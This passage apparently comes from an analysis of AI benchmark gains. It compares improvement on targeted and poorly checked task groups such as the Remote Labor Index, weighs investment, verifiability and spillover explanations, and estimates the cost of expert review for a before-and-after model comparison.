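| Untargeted, poorly checked | Remote Labor Index | From 15.8% to 41.3% in about four months | Best score from a single lab |

Three of the four groups made large gains. The exception is medicine, which the labs did target. None of the explanations predicts that combination. The large gain on freelance projects is the most surprising result, because the investment and verifiability explanations both predict the smallest gain there. If the index is sound, spillover explains more of the gains than either side allows. But if Anthropic has been training for projects of this kind, they belong with the targeted fields, and the investment explanation is much more plausible.

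Researchers may not have to wait years to do this properly. If a lab still offers its older models, they can give new tasks to a model from before the hiring and one from after it. The expensive part is judging the poorly checked work. GDPval put the average cost of an expert's review at $86, so reviewing both models' work on two groups of 1,000 tasks would cost about $344,000.
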